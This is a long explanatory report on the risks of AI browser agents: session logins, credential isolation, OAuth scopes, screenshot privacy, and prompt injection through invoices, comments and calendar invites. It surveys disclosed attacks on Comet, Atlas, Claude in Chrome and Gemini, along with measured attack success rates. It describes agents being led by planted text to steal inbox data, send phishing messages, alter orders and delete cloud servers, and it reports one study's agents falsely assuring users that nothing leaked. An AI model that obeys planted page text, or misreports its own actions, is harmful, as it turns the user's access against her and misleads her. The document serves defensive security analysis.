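4. She types her username and password into a secure form and completes any two-factor step, such as entering a code from her phone. The details go directly to the remote browser. The model doesn't see the username or password, and ChatGPT doesn't store them.
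5. The accounting service accepts the login and places a session cookie in the cloud browser. ChatGPT goes back to the invoices.
6. The cookie stays after the task is finished, so the next task starts signed in. This continues until the session expires or she clears the site's data in ChatGPT's settings.

The phishing check addresses the risk that an agent following links will end up on a convincing copy of the right page, but it applies only at sign-in. From step 5 onwards, the agent needs neither the password nor the code, because the cookie is enough. Notebookcheck pointed this out the day after the launch, and noted that the cookie now sits on a machine the user can't see.

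Persistent logins are convenient and easy to forget. In MacStories' test, logins made on an iPhone also worked when the reviewer later used ChatGPT on a Mac. Other sign-ins failed because a site's security measures blocked them, the login panel never appeared, or the browser froze when the reviewer tried to take over.

A website's ordinary "Sign out" button ends only the session in the user's own browser, so it doesn't sign the agent out. Some services also show customers a list of active sessions and let them end any of them, or sign out everywhere at once. If the accounting company offers this, the office manager should be able to end the cloud browser's session from her own computer, without relying on OpenAI. Notebookcheck says that the user can sign the agent out only in ChatGPT's settings, but that may not hold for services with these controls.

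### Keeping the password from the model

Developers have good reasons to keep passwords out of a model's context. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) argues that a secret in the context gets copied into systems built to store and retrieve information, and that it is then hard to tell how far it has spread. Someone who finds the password in an old log can sign in from anywhere and try it on the user's other accounts.

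1Password for Claude is designed to prevent this. The password-manager company 1Password launched it on 16 July 2026, according to MacRumors' *1Password for Claude Lets AI Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords* (2026). When Claude reaches a login page, it asks 1Password for access and can give a short reason. 1Password treats the request as an unproven claim and shows it to the user, who approves it, picks a different login or refuses. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* explains that the user confirms the choice with biometrics, such as a fingerprint. 1Password fills in the login only on a page that matches a website saved with that login, which should defeat most lookalike sites.

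Claude stops reading the page while 1Password enters the details and submits the form. If the submission fails, 1Password wipes the fields before Claude resumes reading. Claude receives the login's title, username and saved websites, but never the password or the one-time code. 1Password keeps the approved login encrypted in memory and discards it when the task ends, the browser closes or nine hours pass, whichever comes first. The integration works only on Macs and doesn't support passkeys, which replace a password with a key held on the user's devices.

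Like 1Password, Copilot Studio encrypts passwords, keeps them from the model and ties them to a domain. With 1Password, a person approves each release of a login, whereas in Copilot Studio the agent's maker approves once, and the agent can then sign in every night for months. Copilot Studio works this way because its agents are meant to run when nobody is available to approve a login. But if a service asks for the password again before a sensitive change, an agent that fills login prompts automatically might pass that check too.

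Neither system restricts the agent once it is inside the account, because hiding the password does not limit what the session can do. 1Password says in its list of accepted risks that its guarantees cover storing, approving and filling in credentials, and that Claude's own safeguards govern everything after sign-in. The nine-hour limit applies to 1Password's copy of the login, but the accounting company's session in the browser may last for weeks.

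In the office manager's account, the agent could still change the company's bank details or add a new user who would keep access after the session ended.

### What a session allows that a grant would not

An OAuth grant, unlike a session, includes scopes that limit what a connector can do. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which proposes an authorization system for agents, points out that the service also still enforces the user's own permissions. The connector can therefore do only what both the scopes and the user's role allow.

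A user can limit an application's access only as narrowly as the service's scopes allow. In *Create more granular accounting scopes*, a customer of the accounting software company Xero complained that nobody could let an application handle sales invoices without also giving it every bank transaction, because one scope covered both. For applications created from 2 March 2026, Xero replaced two broad scopes with ten narrower ones, according to GJ's guide for programmers, *Xero Scopes*. Databuzz's *Changes to Xero Accounting API Scopes* lists some of them, including separate scopes for invoices, payments, bank transactions and manual journals. Older applications have until September 2027 to change.

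Suppose the office manager's accounting company divides its scopes in the same way, and she gives a connector access to invoices, bank transactions and payments.

| Function in the dashboard | Needed for the task? | Grant for invoices, bank transactions and payments | Office manager's session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read November's invoices | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read the bank record | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
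| Record that a payment settles an invoice | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Alter invoices from other months | No | Allowed | Allowed |
| Enter a manual journal (a correction to the books) | No | Refused | Allowed |
| Export the customer records | No | Refused | Allowed |
| Add a user | No | Refused | Allowed |
| Change the company's bank details | No | Refused | Allowed |

The grant removes the four most dangerous functions that the task doesn't need. It can still allow more than the task needs, because a scope covers a kind of action rather than a particular one. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a scope that lets an agent make transfers but can't restrict it to transferring $100 to Bob. A proposed extension to OAuth would let a scope include such details, but each payment would then need its own scope, and the user would again have to confirm every step.

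Many grants are also broader than they need to be. Xeroom (2026), a WordPress plug-in that connects to Xero, requests by default only the access it needs to handle invoices, contacts, payments and attachments, but other programmers don't have to limit their requests this way. According to Xero's *Granular Scopes*, scopes add up, so when a customer re-authorises an older application, the application keeps its old broad scope alongside the new narrow ones. In September 2026 HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, also began to replace its remaining broad scopes with narrower ones, for example by separating permission to read from permission to write.

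A grant is usually easier to revoke than a session, though people can still look for the setting in the wrong place. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that changing an app's permissions in ChatGPT changes when ChatGPT must ask for approval, but doesn't withdraw the access the other service granted. To withdraw that access, the user has to disconnect the account.

### How email widens the reach

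Email is probably the most important account an agent can reach, because other services use it to confirm who their customers are. Anyone can click "Forgot password" on the accounting company's login page, and the service sends a reset link to the office manager's inbox. An agent that has her inbox open can request the link, follow it and set a new password. It can also read the one-time codes that services send by email. Keeping her old password from the model doesn't prevent this, because the agent never needs it.

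The weakness is widespread. In *The 2FA Illusion*, Wang, Arora and Reiter examined how 50 major websites handled logins and password resets in 2024, and found that two-factor login on some of them was hardly more secure than a single factor. They cite two earlier studies, by Li and colleagues (2018) and by Amft and colleagues. The first found that 89.1% of 239 high-traffic websites let users reset a password with access to email alone. The second simulated being locked out of 71 live accounts and recovered 52.1% of them using only the registered email address. An accounting or banking service may well be stricter than the popular sites in these samples, but most customers don't learn what their provider requires until they lose a password.

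A connector limited to reading email has much the same problem, because reset links and codes are ordinary text in messages, and read-only access exposes all of them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for the cloud browser's predecessor, uses this risk as its example of prompt injection. In the example, a user asks for a restaurant that suits her calendar and emails, and a web page contains a malicious comment with instructions for the agent to fetch a reset code from Gmail and send it to another site.

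An agent with access to several accounts can cause harm even without an attacker. *AgentTell* (2026) tested whether agents' actions on one site would reveal what they had read in an account on another. In one scenario, the agent sees on a signed-in page that the user is the minutes secretary of a union. She later asks it to register her for a community event run by several local organisations, and the form has a separate route for union members. If the agent picks that route, the event website's log records her membership, although she had asked the agent to keep it private. Agents that had read about a user's affiliation chose the matching route in 90.3% of sessions. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent assured the user that it had disclosed no personal or account information.

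### Ways to narrow the access

The easiest precaution is a separate browser profile, which has its own cookies and settings within the same browser. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a profile with no access to sensitive accounts. If the office manager uses the extension only in that profile, and signs in there only to the accounting service, the agent can't reach her email and bank sessions. It can still do anything her role allows in the accounting dashboard.

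To narrow that role, she needs a second account at the service with fewer permissions. Microsoft similarly recommends that Copilot Studio agents use an account with only the permissions the work requires, on a machine used for nothing else. A restricted account is the closest equivalent of a scope for an agent that works through the screen. It may also make the service's activity log more useful, since the agent's changes would appear under a different name from hers.

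But the service decides which roles exist. Xero has an invoice-only role, discussed in a customer forum request titled *Allow Invoice only users to use the API*. A role like that would stop an agent from adding users or changing bank details, but it would probably also hide the bank record the agent needs for reconciliation. The office manager may have to choose between a role with too little access for the job and one with far too much. An extra account may also cost money.

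An allowlist restricts the agent to certain websites. On Anthropic's business plans, administrators can set one for Claude in Chrome, and the same list applies to the browser built into Cowork. Anthropic suggests starting with a restrictive list and expanding it over time. An allowlist helps keep the agent off unrelated sites and prevents some leaks, but it applies to whole sites. If the accounting company's site is on the list, the allowlist lets the agent open both the list of invoices and the page for changing bank details.

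Allowlists also differ in what they block. In the preview of Copilot Studio, the agent couldn't click or type on a site outside the list, but it could open the site. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that is allowed to use only microsoft.com and the Edge browser but can still open Bing. Text on an opened page may reach the model, and the site's owner can learn something from the visit.

The profile and the allowlist limit which accounts the agent can reach, while the limited role restricts what it can do inside an account. Clearing the agent's cookies after a task limits how long the access lasts, but it means signing in again next time.

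A better solution would be for services to recognise agents and give them their own access. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (2026) presents a prototype of such a website. The user sets the access scopes for each of her agents, the agent proves its identity to a separate authorization service, and the website then decides which data the agent may see and how long its session lasts. In tests, the system refused every unauthorised request. The office manager's accounting company would have to build this for her, and the companies that run the obscure portals where people most want computer use are probably the least likely to do so.

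### What the screenshots capture

An agent that works from screenshots records more than its task requires. Claude in Chrome captures whatever is visible in the tabs where it works, and the images become part of the conversation. It also takes a screenshot of the active tab when the user opens the side panel, before she asks for anything. If an agent controls the whole desktop, its screenshots can include a chat window or a document that happens to be open.

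In the accounting dashboard, the screenshots would show suppliers' bank details, customers' names and addresses, and perhaps a colleague's expense claims. The office manager chose to use the agent, but these people did not, and they will probably never find out that it was used. Anthropic warns users that the screenshots may contain other people's private information.

Several copies may then exist. Claude's side panel saves sessions to the user's history, and she can reopen them on other devices. An automated check of Claude's actions can also process the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy in its record of the check. Anthropic doesn't offer zero data retention for Claude in Chrome, so a business that needs its data deleted immediately after use can't arrange this.

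OpenAI gave the most detail about its older ChatGPT agent, which it has since withdrawn. OpenAI kept screenshots until the user deleted the conversation, then removed them within 90 days. A limited number of staff and outside contractors could view them to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user had opted out, improve the models. For the current cloud browser, OpenAI says only that it handles information from websites according to the user's data-control settings.

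Companies can also use screenshots as evidence of what an agent did. Copilot Studio can replay a session image by image, so staff can see whether the agent misread the screen or clicked the wrong button. Administrators can store everything, leave out the screenshots or keep a minimal log, and can set retention anywhere from seven days to indefinitely. According to Microsoft's *Supercharge Your Agents with Computer Use in Copilot Studio*, only the agent's owner can open the screenshots in its history. A company that keeps screenshots for years can explain old mistakes, but it also builds up a second store of customer data, in images that are hard to search and therefore hard to delete on request.

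Researchers are trying to remove personal data before a screenshot leaves the user's device. *CAPED* (2026) proposes a method for phones and also describes WebPII, a system that detects and blacks out personal details in images of web pages. A filter also has to take the task into account when choosing which details to hide, because the agent fails if it hides too much. To match an invoice, for example, the agent needs Acme's name and the amount, but not the home address of a customer further down the page.

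### Regulated data

Developers address these risks partly by advising against using the products for sensitive work. Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome to manage financial accounts, legal documents or medical information, to access work accounts with sensitive company data, or to interact with sites that contain other people's personal information. In its early guidance for Copilot Studio, Microsoft said computer use was not intended for making financial transactions or recommending or scoring people in areas such as hiring and healthcare.

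Taken literally, Anthropic's list rules out the office manager's dashboard on at least two counts. Yet the company's example use for the extension is collecting invoices from vendor portals, and OpenAI suggests reconciling invoices in accounting software. The advice and the advertising seem inconsistent, and a user who reads only the product page will see the more permissive version.

In the United States, the health-privacy law HIPAA generally requires a clinic or insurer to have a business associate agreement with any supplier that handles patient information on its behalf. Anthropic signs such agreements for some of its products, but they don't cover the Claude in Chrome extension. In organisations that have enabled Anthropic's HIPAA settings, the extension is off by default. If an administrator turns it on, they must also allow specific sites or change the default policy before Claude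 can open anything. Even then, the agreement doesn't apply. If a clinic's office manager uses the extension to reconcile patient bills, the screenshots sent to Anthropic will include names and treatments, without the protection that the clinic arranged for its other data.

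## How text on a web page can redirect the agent

An agent in the office manager's session can use all her permissions, and it reads a lot of text that she didn't write. A supplier who can't sign in to her accounting dashboard can still send her an invoice that the agent will open there. If text in the invoice leads the agent to change bank details, the accounting service will accept the change as hers.

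### One input with several authors

The model receives everything in its context, from the user's request to the current page, as a single sequence of tokens. The harness adds markers to show where each part came from, and developers train their models to follow the user and treat a page only as information. This makes the model less likely to follow an instruction written in an invoice, but it still might, because it processes the marked text the same way as everything else, and anything in the context can affect its next action.

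Databases once had a similar weakness. A customer could type a fragment of a database command into a name field, and a carelessly written program would run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the customer's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. Language models have no equally strict separation between instructions and other text, and people want them to interpret the text.

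The agent can't ignore every instruction on a page either, because dashboards are full of useful ones, such as "select a bank account to continue". An agent paying an invoice should quote a reference number if the invoice includes a request for one. The model has to judge each time whether an instruction belongs to its task, and an attacker writes text to sway that judgement. *Grand Theft Atlas*, from Zenity Labs, the research arm of the security company Zenity, uses the term "intent collision" for cases where the model merges the attacker's goal and the user's request into one plan. The agent then carries out the attacker's steps as part of the job.

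Attackers can hide such text from people. *Browserul care face totul în locul tău poate vedea totul despre tine*, from the Romanian technology site Playtech, mentions text in the background colour, text of zero size and comments in a page's code. Hiding the text matters less if the office manager has gone to lunch and left the agent working, because nobody is looking at the page.

Better training makes models harder to fool, but attackers then look for new wording. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) write in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that OpenAI has acknowledged that perfect protection inside the model is impossible.

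### Where outsiders can write in a dashboard

A signed-in page feels private, but much of its text may come from people who have no account there.

| Place | Who can write there | A task that makes the agent read it |
|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | Customers, and often anyone with an email address | Sort this morning's tickets by urgency |
| Product reviews | Buyers, or people posing as buyers | Summarise this month's complaints |
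| Invoices and receipts | Suppliers, or people posing as suppliers | Reconcile November's invoices |
| Payment references | Anyone who sends the company money | Match payments to invoices |
| Calendar invitations | Anyone who knows the user's address | Prepare for tomorrow's meetings |
| Shared documents | Anyone with permission to edit or comment | Draft a report from the project folder |

A stranger can fit little more than a short line in a payment reference, but can write pages in a shared document. The company can't close most of these places to outsiders, because it needs them to write there.

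*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an attacker who owns the whole page, such as a form they built in Google Forms, from one who can only post on it, such as in a Reddit comment. For web dashboards, posting is the greater worry. Even if the accounting company is honest and well defended, its pages will display whatever the supplier typed. An allowlist doesn't help, because the text appears on a site that the list permits.

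### The compiler and the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, the program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory. To collect statistics on how people used the programming language, its staff gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory, which also held the billing records.

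Users could ask the compiler to save debugging output to a file they chose. One user gave the name of the billing file. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system allowed the write, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy finds a problem with each obvious fix. The compiler couldn't refuse to write outside the user's directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Checking for the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when the compiler gained an extra permission. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, with no way to specify which to use for a particular file. He calls such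 a program a confused deputy.

A browser agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It acts with the authority of the office manager's session, as the compiler acted with the company's permission, and it takes its target from text on the page, as the compiler took the name of the billing file from the user. The accounting service, like Tymshare's operating system, checks only that the request comes with the necessary permission. A supplier who isn't allowed to change the bank details on file can therefore put new ones on a page read by an agent that is allowed to change them.

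The agent is a more dangerous deputy than Tymshare's compiler, which used the file name it received only as the place to write debugging output. An agent can take both the action and the target from the page, so text in an invoice could lead it to export the customer records or add a user.

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler. For the office manager, this would mean giving the agent permission only to match November's payments, instead of a session with access to the whole account.

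That would protect the bank details but not the matching. To reconcile invoices, the agent has to take names and amounts from documents that suppliers wrote. Because the agent is permitted to match payments, a supplier could still try to get the wrong payment matched through what he writes.

### Forged requests and genuine forms

Websites have dealt with a confused deputy before, the browser. In cross-site request forgery, the office manager is signed in to the accounting dashboard and opens a malicious page in another tab. Code on that page makes her browser send the accounting service a request to add a user. Browsers traditionally attached the session cookie to every request to a service, whichever page had started it, so the server treated the request as hers. The attack works even though the same-origin policy stops the malicious page from reading the server's reply.

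Services now use several defences, often together:

- The server puts a random value in a hidden field of its own form and rejects any submission without it. The same-origin policy keeps other sites from reading the value.
- A setting on the session cookie makes the browser leave it out of requests that another site starts.
- The server checks a header in which the browser states the origin of the page that sent the request.

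An agent redirected by a prompt injection opens the dashboard's own "Add user" page, fills in the form and presses "Save", so it doesn't need to forge a request. The form includes the hidden value, the browser attaches the cookie because the request starts on the accounting site, and the header gives the right origin. The checks work as intended and all pass, because they establish only which page sent the request and can't establish whether the office manager wanted it.

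SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes how agents like the one in Atlas bring back this old attack. The accounting company could ask for a password or a one-time code before it adds a user. That works if only the office manager can supply it, but much less well if the agent has her inbox open or can use stored credentials.

### A channel between sites

The same-origin policy still restricts scripts when an agent is running, but it doesn't cover the model's context, through which information can travel from one site to another.

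Suppose the agent reads the office manager's bank balance in one tab. Everything from that turn, including the balance, stays in the agent's context. Twenty turns later, the agent opens a supplier's online form, finds a planted request for the balance, and types in the figure. *Mind the Web* concludes that the policy can't protect against such transfers, because the browser treats the agent's actions across sites as authorised.

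Wang and colleagues compare this with cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets malicious code into a trusted site's page so that it runs with that site's access. With an agent, the attacker needs no code, because the model carries out the planted text as if it were a script.

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, divides an agentic browser into zones that deserve different levels of trust. These include the agent's conversation, the remote servers that run the model, each website the user visits, and the wider internet. Data shouldn't pass between zones without controls, but an agent that works on several sites has to carry data between them.

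A browser could block all such transfers, but this would also block much of the agent's useful work. If suppliers email their invoices, the agent has to copy figures from the office manager's inbox into the accounting dashboard, which has a different origin. The browser can't distinguish this from copying her bank balance into a supplier's form. Only her request shows which transfer she wanted, and she may not have stated it explicitly.

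Data can leak without any attacker. Wang and colleagues placed a page from one site inside a page from another and gave the agent an innocent request, such as to summarise everything on the page and put the summary in a text box. The agent copied private details from the inner page into the outer one in every run of this test. They saw no such leaks when the agent visited the same kinds of page one after the other, with nothing planted in them. Without an attacker, the risk seems to come mainly from pages that combine content from several sites.

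Text on a page can also redirect the agent later, through its memory. Roesner and Kohlbrenner visited test pages about a fictional Alice on different sites, then asked Comet which animals she liked, and its answer combined pages from earlier conversations. They describe a scenario in which a user visits a fake bank website, which the agent may recognise as fake at the time. Weeks later, she asks for her bank's telephone number, and the agent gives her the one from the fake site because its memory no longer connects the number with its source. A false statement on a page the agent has read is enough to cause this, even without a planted instruction.

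### Seven browsers at the University of Washington

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents. They assumed that some prompt injections would succeed and asked whether the browser would then limit the damage, rather than trying to devise clever injections.

The researchers built test pages on two separate domains. Some of these pages displayed a page from the other domain in a frame. They asked each agent to summarise the pages, type into text boxes and report what it could see. As a rough test of prompt injection, they also asked the agent to follow the page's instructions.

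| Agent | Reads an embedded page from another site | Types into a page at the user's request | Typed what the page instructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | With permission | With permission |
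| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

To steal data this way, an attacker needs an agent that can read from one site and write to another, and an injection that works. Atlas, Gemini, Claude and Comet all had this access. The researchers completed the theft on Atlas in Agent Mode, both from an embedded page to the page around it and in the opposite direction. They found no working injection for the other three, but they didn't search hard for one.

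Stealing from an outer page is the more realistic of the two. Stealing from an embedded page is harder because most sites with private information no longer let other sites embed their pages, or their cookies don't work inside another site's frame. But many pages embed advertisements. If the office manager's email service did so, an advertisement could contain text that makes the agent copy her messages into the advertisement.

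Text on one site could also make the same four products act on another. For example, a malicious page could have the agent fill in and submit a form elsewhere. Claude for Chrome could do more, because its extension could run its own code in web pages, including pages from another site in a frame. The researchers showed this by asking Claude to change a frame's background colour. Claude and Atlas in Agent Mode could also read a password that appeared on the screen only as dots.

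The two agents that could do less, Firefox's and Copilot in Edge, were safer, but neither could have reconciled the office manager's invoices. Firefox's agent received only the text of the outer page, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise it. Copilot could read tabs from different sites without asking permission, but it couldn't type anything into a page, so an attacker would have had no obvious way to get the data out.

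The researchers reported their findings to all the developers. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies, while OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. According to a University of Washington article, Perplexity had not answered when the paper came out and later declined the report too, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond.

OpenAI's objection to the rough test was reasonable, since a user who asks an agent to obey a page has done part of the attacker's work. But the study was about what happens after an injection succeeds, and Zenity had sent OpenAI complete attacks on Atlas in January. The browsers have changed since the tests, and the models' refusals may have changed most. The basic finding should hold for longer, because any agent that can read and write across sites depends on the model to resist planted text. Roesner and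 Kohlbrenner advised people to avoid agentic browsers for now.

### What security companies have disclosed

Brave, which makes a competing browser, published one of the early demonstrations in August 2025. Its researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Perplexity's Comet to summarise the page. According to Playtech, the agent got the user's email address from her Perplexity account, requested a one-time code and opened her Gmail.

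Two months later LayerX, a browser security company, showed that a malicious link could make Comet send out data from connected services. AI Central's *Open Sesame!* reports that Perplexity at first judged that this had no security impact.

On 7 May 2026, LayerX published its best-known finding, a vulnerability in Claude in Chrome that it named ClaudeBleed. The attack came from another browser extension, not from text on a web page. According to SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover*, Claude's extension accepted commands from any script running on Claude's website without checking who had put the script there. Another extension, even one with no special permissions, could pass its commands off as genuine. In the demonstration, Claude found a file marked "Top Secret" in Google Drive and shared it with an outsider.

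LayerX reported the ClaudeBleed flaw on 27 April, according to VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious add-ons hijack AI actions*. Anthropic replied that it already knew about the problem and would fix it, according to CSO Online's *Claude in Chrome is taking orders from the wrong extensions* (2026). On 6 May Anthropic released a new version that asked permission before sensitive actions, but LayerX got past this within three hours, according to AI Central. The flaw was an ordinary programming mistake that a proper check on the sender would fix, but no such check exists for the words on a page that the agent is supposed to read.

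Zenity's research covered the most products, starting with Comet. In March 2026 the company showed that a calendar invitation could make Comet's agent read files on the user's computer and send them to an attacker, while still giving the user the answer she expected. A related attack took passwords from the user's password manager. Perplexity had fixed the underlying problem in the browser before Zenity published its findings, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026).

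At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity presented attacks on five products. In its demonstrations on Atlas, the user asked the agent to sign her up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. A planted comment under the post led the agent to send phishing messages to all her WhatsApp contacts. In another attack, the agent filled a basket in the user's Amazon account and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. A hard-coded limit in Atlas stopped the agent from pressing the final purchase button but didn't cover every way to place an order, and the purchase went through.

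In one attack on Claude in Chrome, the user only had to ask for a summary of her latest emails, one of which contained hidden instructions. SecurityWeek reports that the attack could copy her inbox, share every file in her Google Drive, and take over her Slack and X accounts by reading the verification codes that arrived by email.

The demonstration closest to work in a business dashboard involved Gemini in Chrome. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026) reports that the researchers made Gemini delete a customer's instances (rented virtual computers) at Amazon Web Services. A company's website may run on such machines, so deleting them could do far more damage than an unwanted purchase. In Microsoft Edge, a calendar invitation sent Copilot to a website that ran malware.

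The developers responded to the reports in different ways. Zenity reported the Atlas attacks on 11 January, and OpenAI acknowledged in February that they reflected meaningful risks. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports that OpenAI strengthened Atlas's protections during the year and extended them to browsing in the newer ChatGPT app. Anthropic classified the reports it received in December 2025 and January 2026 as "informative". According to SC Media, Google was the only one of the five companies to patch everything Zenity reported to it, and it paid the researchers a $1,000 reward.

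Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a flaw. In the abstract of the talk *PleaseFix*, Zenity's co-founder Bargury (2026) calls the weaknesses design choices rather than vulnerabilities. Zenity Labs likewise says that Atlas can't be patched, because the agent's whole purpose is to read content and act on it. This argument is persuasive about prompt injection in general, but developers can still prevent particular consequences. Perplexity kept Comet's agent away from local files without first solving prompt injection, and Atlas's limit on the purchase button still worked when its other defences failed.

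Press reports disagree about which product did best. SC Media wrote that only Chrome with Gemini did well, partly because the researchers couldn't get it to tamper with local files. Gulf News reported that Atlas had the strongest protections, and Zenity Labs' own report also called Atlas "the most hardened agentic browser we have tested". The assessments may differ because Zenity was describing the barriers that OpenAI built into Atlas, while SC Media also gave Google credit for its repairs. Atlas has since closed, so Google's record of repairs is more useful to anyone choosing a product now than a ranking that puts Atlas first.

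Zenity also sells security for AI agents and announced $125 million in new investment the same week as the talk, so it had good commercial reasons to make the problem look serious. But Roesner and Kohlbrenner independently reached a similar conclusion about the same-origin policy, and their funding came partly from Microsoft, which makes one of the browsers they tested.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

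Researchers carried out all of these attacks to show they were possible. They chose the user's request and knew which product would read their text. A criminal who leaves a comment under a popular post has to wait for someone with a vulnerable agent, a suitable request and the right accounts open. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* (2026) notes that Zenity's research did not confirm widespread exploitation.

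Zenity found one real campaign, but it spread through agent skills, which are packages of instructions that people install to teach an agent a new task. Attackers copied legitimate skills in a public registry run by the software company Vercel and waited until the copies had built up a clean record. They then added instructions for the agent to look for passwords and access keys on software developers' machines and send them out. Zenity (2026) reports that the affected family of skills had been installed well over a million times in total, though that figure doesn't show how many people had anything stolen. Vercel and the code-hosting company GitHub removed the skills within hours of the disclosure.

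The campaign shows that criminals already write instructions for agents to follow. It provides little evidence of how often they do so on ordinary web pages, because a person has to choose to install a skill but can receive an invoice without doing anything.

A lack of confirmed victims would also be weaker evidence of safety here than with most kinds of attack. If the agent changes a supplier's bank details, the accounting company's log will normally list the change under the office manager's own session. She may assume that she or the agent made a mistake, particularly if the invoices she asked about are all matched. To find the real cause, someone would have to compare the agent's record of its actions with the text it was reading at the time, and the invoice that caused the change may look ordinary on the screen.

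## How often these attacks succeed

A demonstration shows that a planted instruction can work, but the office manager would want to know how often it does before she leaves an agent alone with her invoices. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks in a test that make the agent do what the attacker wants. Published rates for models released in 2026 range from zero to more than three-quarters, partly because some models resist better than others and partly because testers count different things.

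### What a success rate counts

Testers build scenarios, each with a task for the agent, a place for the planted text and a harmful action that the text is meant to trigger. For example, the agent might summarise an inbox containing an email with instructions to forward private messages. Suppose the testers make ten attempts at each of ten scenarios, and 10 of the 100 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 10%. The rate per scenario, which counts scenarios where at least one attempt succeeded, is also 10% if all the successes came in one scenario, but 100% if one attempt succeeded in each. The rate per attempt better reflects the danger from a single malicious invoice, while the rate per scenario better reflects the danger from a supplier who can keep sending new ones.

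Tests can use fixed or adaptive attacks. A fixed set is easy to rerun and exposes every model to the same attacks, but a model that resists them all may still fail against new wording. An adaptive attacker observes how the model responds and rewrites the text until an attack succeeds. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic warns that fixed sets can give a false sense of security, and cites work by Nasr and colleagues (2025) in which adaptive attacks got past existing defences.

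Testers can also attack either the model alone or the whole product, including the developer's safeguards. When Anthropic tested its Chrome extension in November 2025, it reported separate results for the model alone, the model with the original safeguards, and the model with an improved set.

These rates cover only cases where an agent encountered an attack. A rate of 4% means that 4% of those attacks worked, not that 4% of all tasks went wrong.

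### Anthropic's tests of July 2026

The July 2026 Opus 5 card reports browser and desktop results separately. In the browser test, professional testers attacked the agent in 129 scenarios that Anthropic had kept out of the models' training. The agent ran in Claude Cowork and always saw the planted text, either in a screenshot or in the page's text. The testers had ten attempts at each scenario, and a program checked whether the attack had worked.

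Anthropic ran the test on the models without added safeguards and again with auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards, which checks what the agent reads and what it is about to do. The figures below are for models with the "thinking" setting on, which means they reason in text before acting.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, bare model | Scenarios broken, bare model | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
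|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |

Opus 5 is far more resistant than Opus 4.8, the model it replaced. But auto mode made a bigger difference than the choice of model: it cut successful attacks on Mythos 5 from nearly three in ten to none. Cowork users with auto mode off still have some protection, because Cowork always checks incoming text for injections, but the July card doesn't give a success rate for browser attacks in that setting.

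The desktop test had only 14 scenarios but allowed 200 attempts at each. The attacks came from Shade, an automated tool made by the security company Gray Swan. Shade refined its attacks on the same scenarios that Anthropic then used for scoring. Without added safeguards, 0.54% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5, 0.82% against Mythos 5 and 7.14% against Opus 4.8. All the successes against Opus 5 came in one scenario. Checking incoming text cut the rate for Opus 5 to 0.25%, but attacks still succeeded in one scenario.

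Mythos 5 resisted attacks almost as well as Opus 5 on the desktop, but in the browser it did almost as badly as Opus 4.8. A model's low attack success rate in one setting is therefore weak evidence about its rate in another.

### Successes concentrated in a few scenarios

The desktop result would look very different if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. The chance of breaking a given scenario at least once in 200 attempts would be

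1 − (1 − 0.0054)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.66

and the attacker would be expected to break about 9 of the 14 scenarios. Only one broke. The 0.54% comes to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, so Shade succeeded in roughly 7.5% of its attempts at that scenario and in none of its 2,600 attempts at the other 13.

The successful browser attacks were also concentrated in a few scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 3.70% of 1,290 attempts, or about 48 times. All of these successes were in 11 scenarios, where more than 40% of attempts worked. If attacks had been equally likely to succeed in every scenario, about 40 scenarios would have had at least one success.

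Opus 5 seems to have a few specific weaknesses rather than a small chance of failing anywhere. The average rate therefore greatly understates the office manager's risk if her invoices resemble one of the weak scenarios, and overstates it if they don't. She can't tell from the card which is true. An attacker who finds a weakness can keep using it, and one who has failed 200 times may do better to try a different kind of page than another version of the same text.

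### How much zero out of 129 can prove

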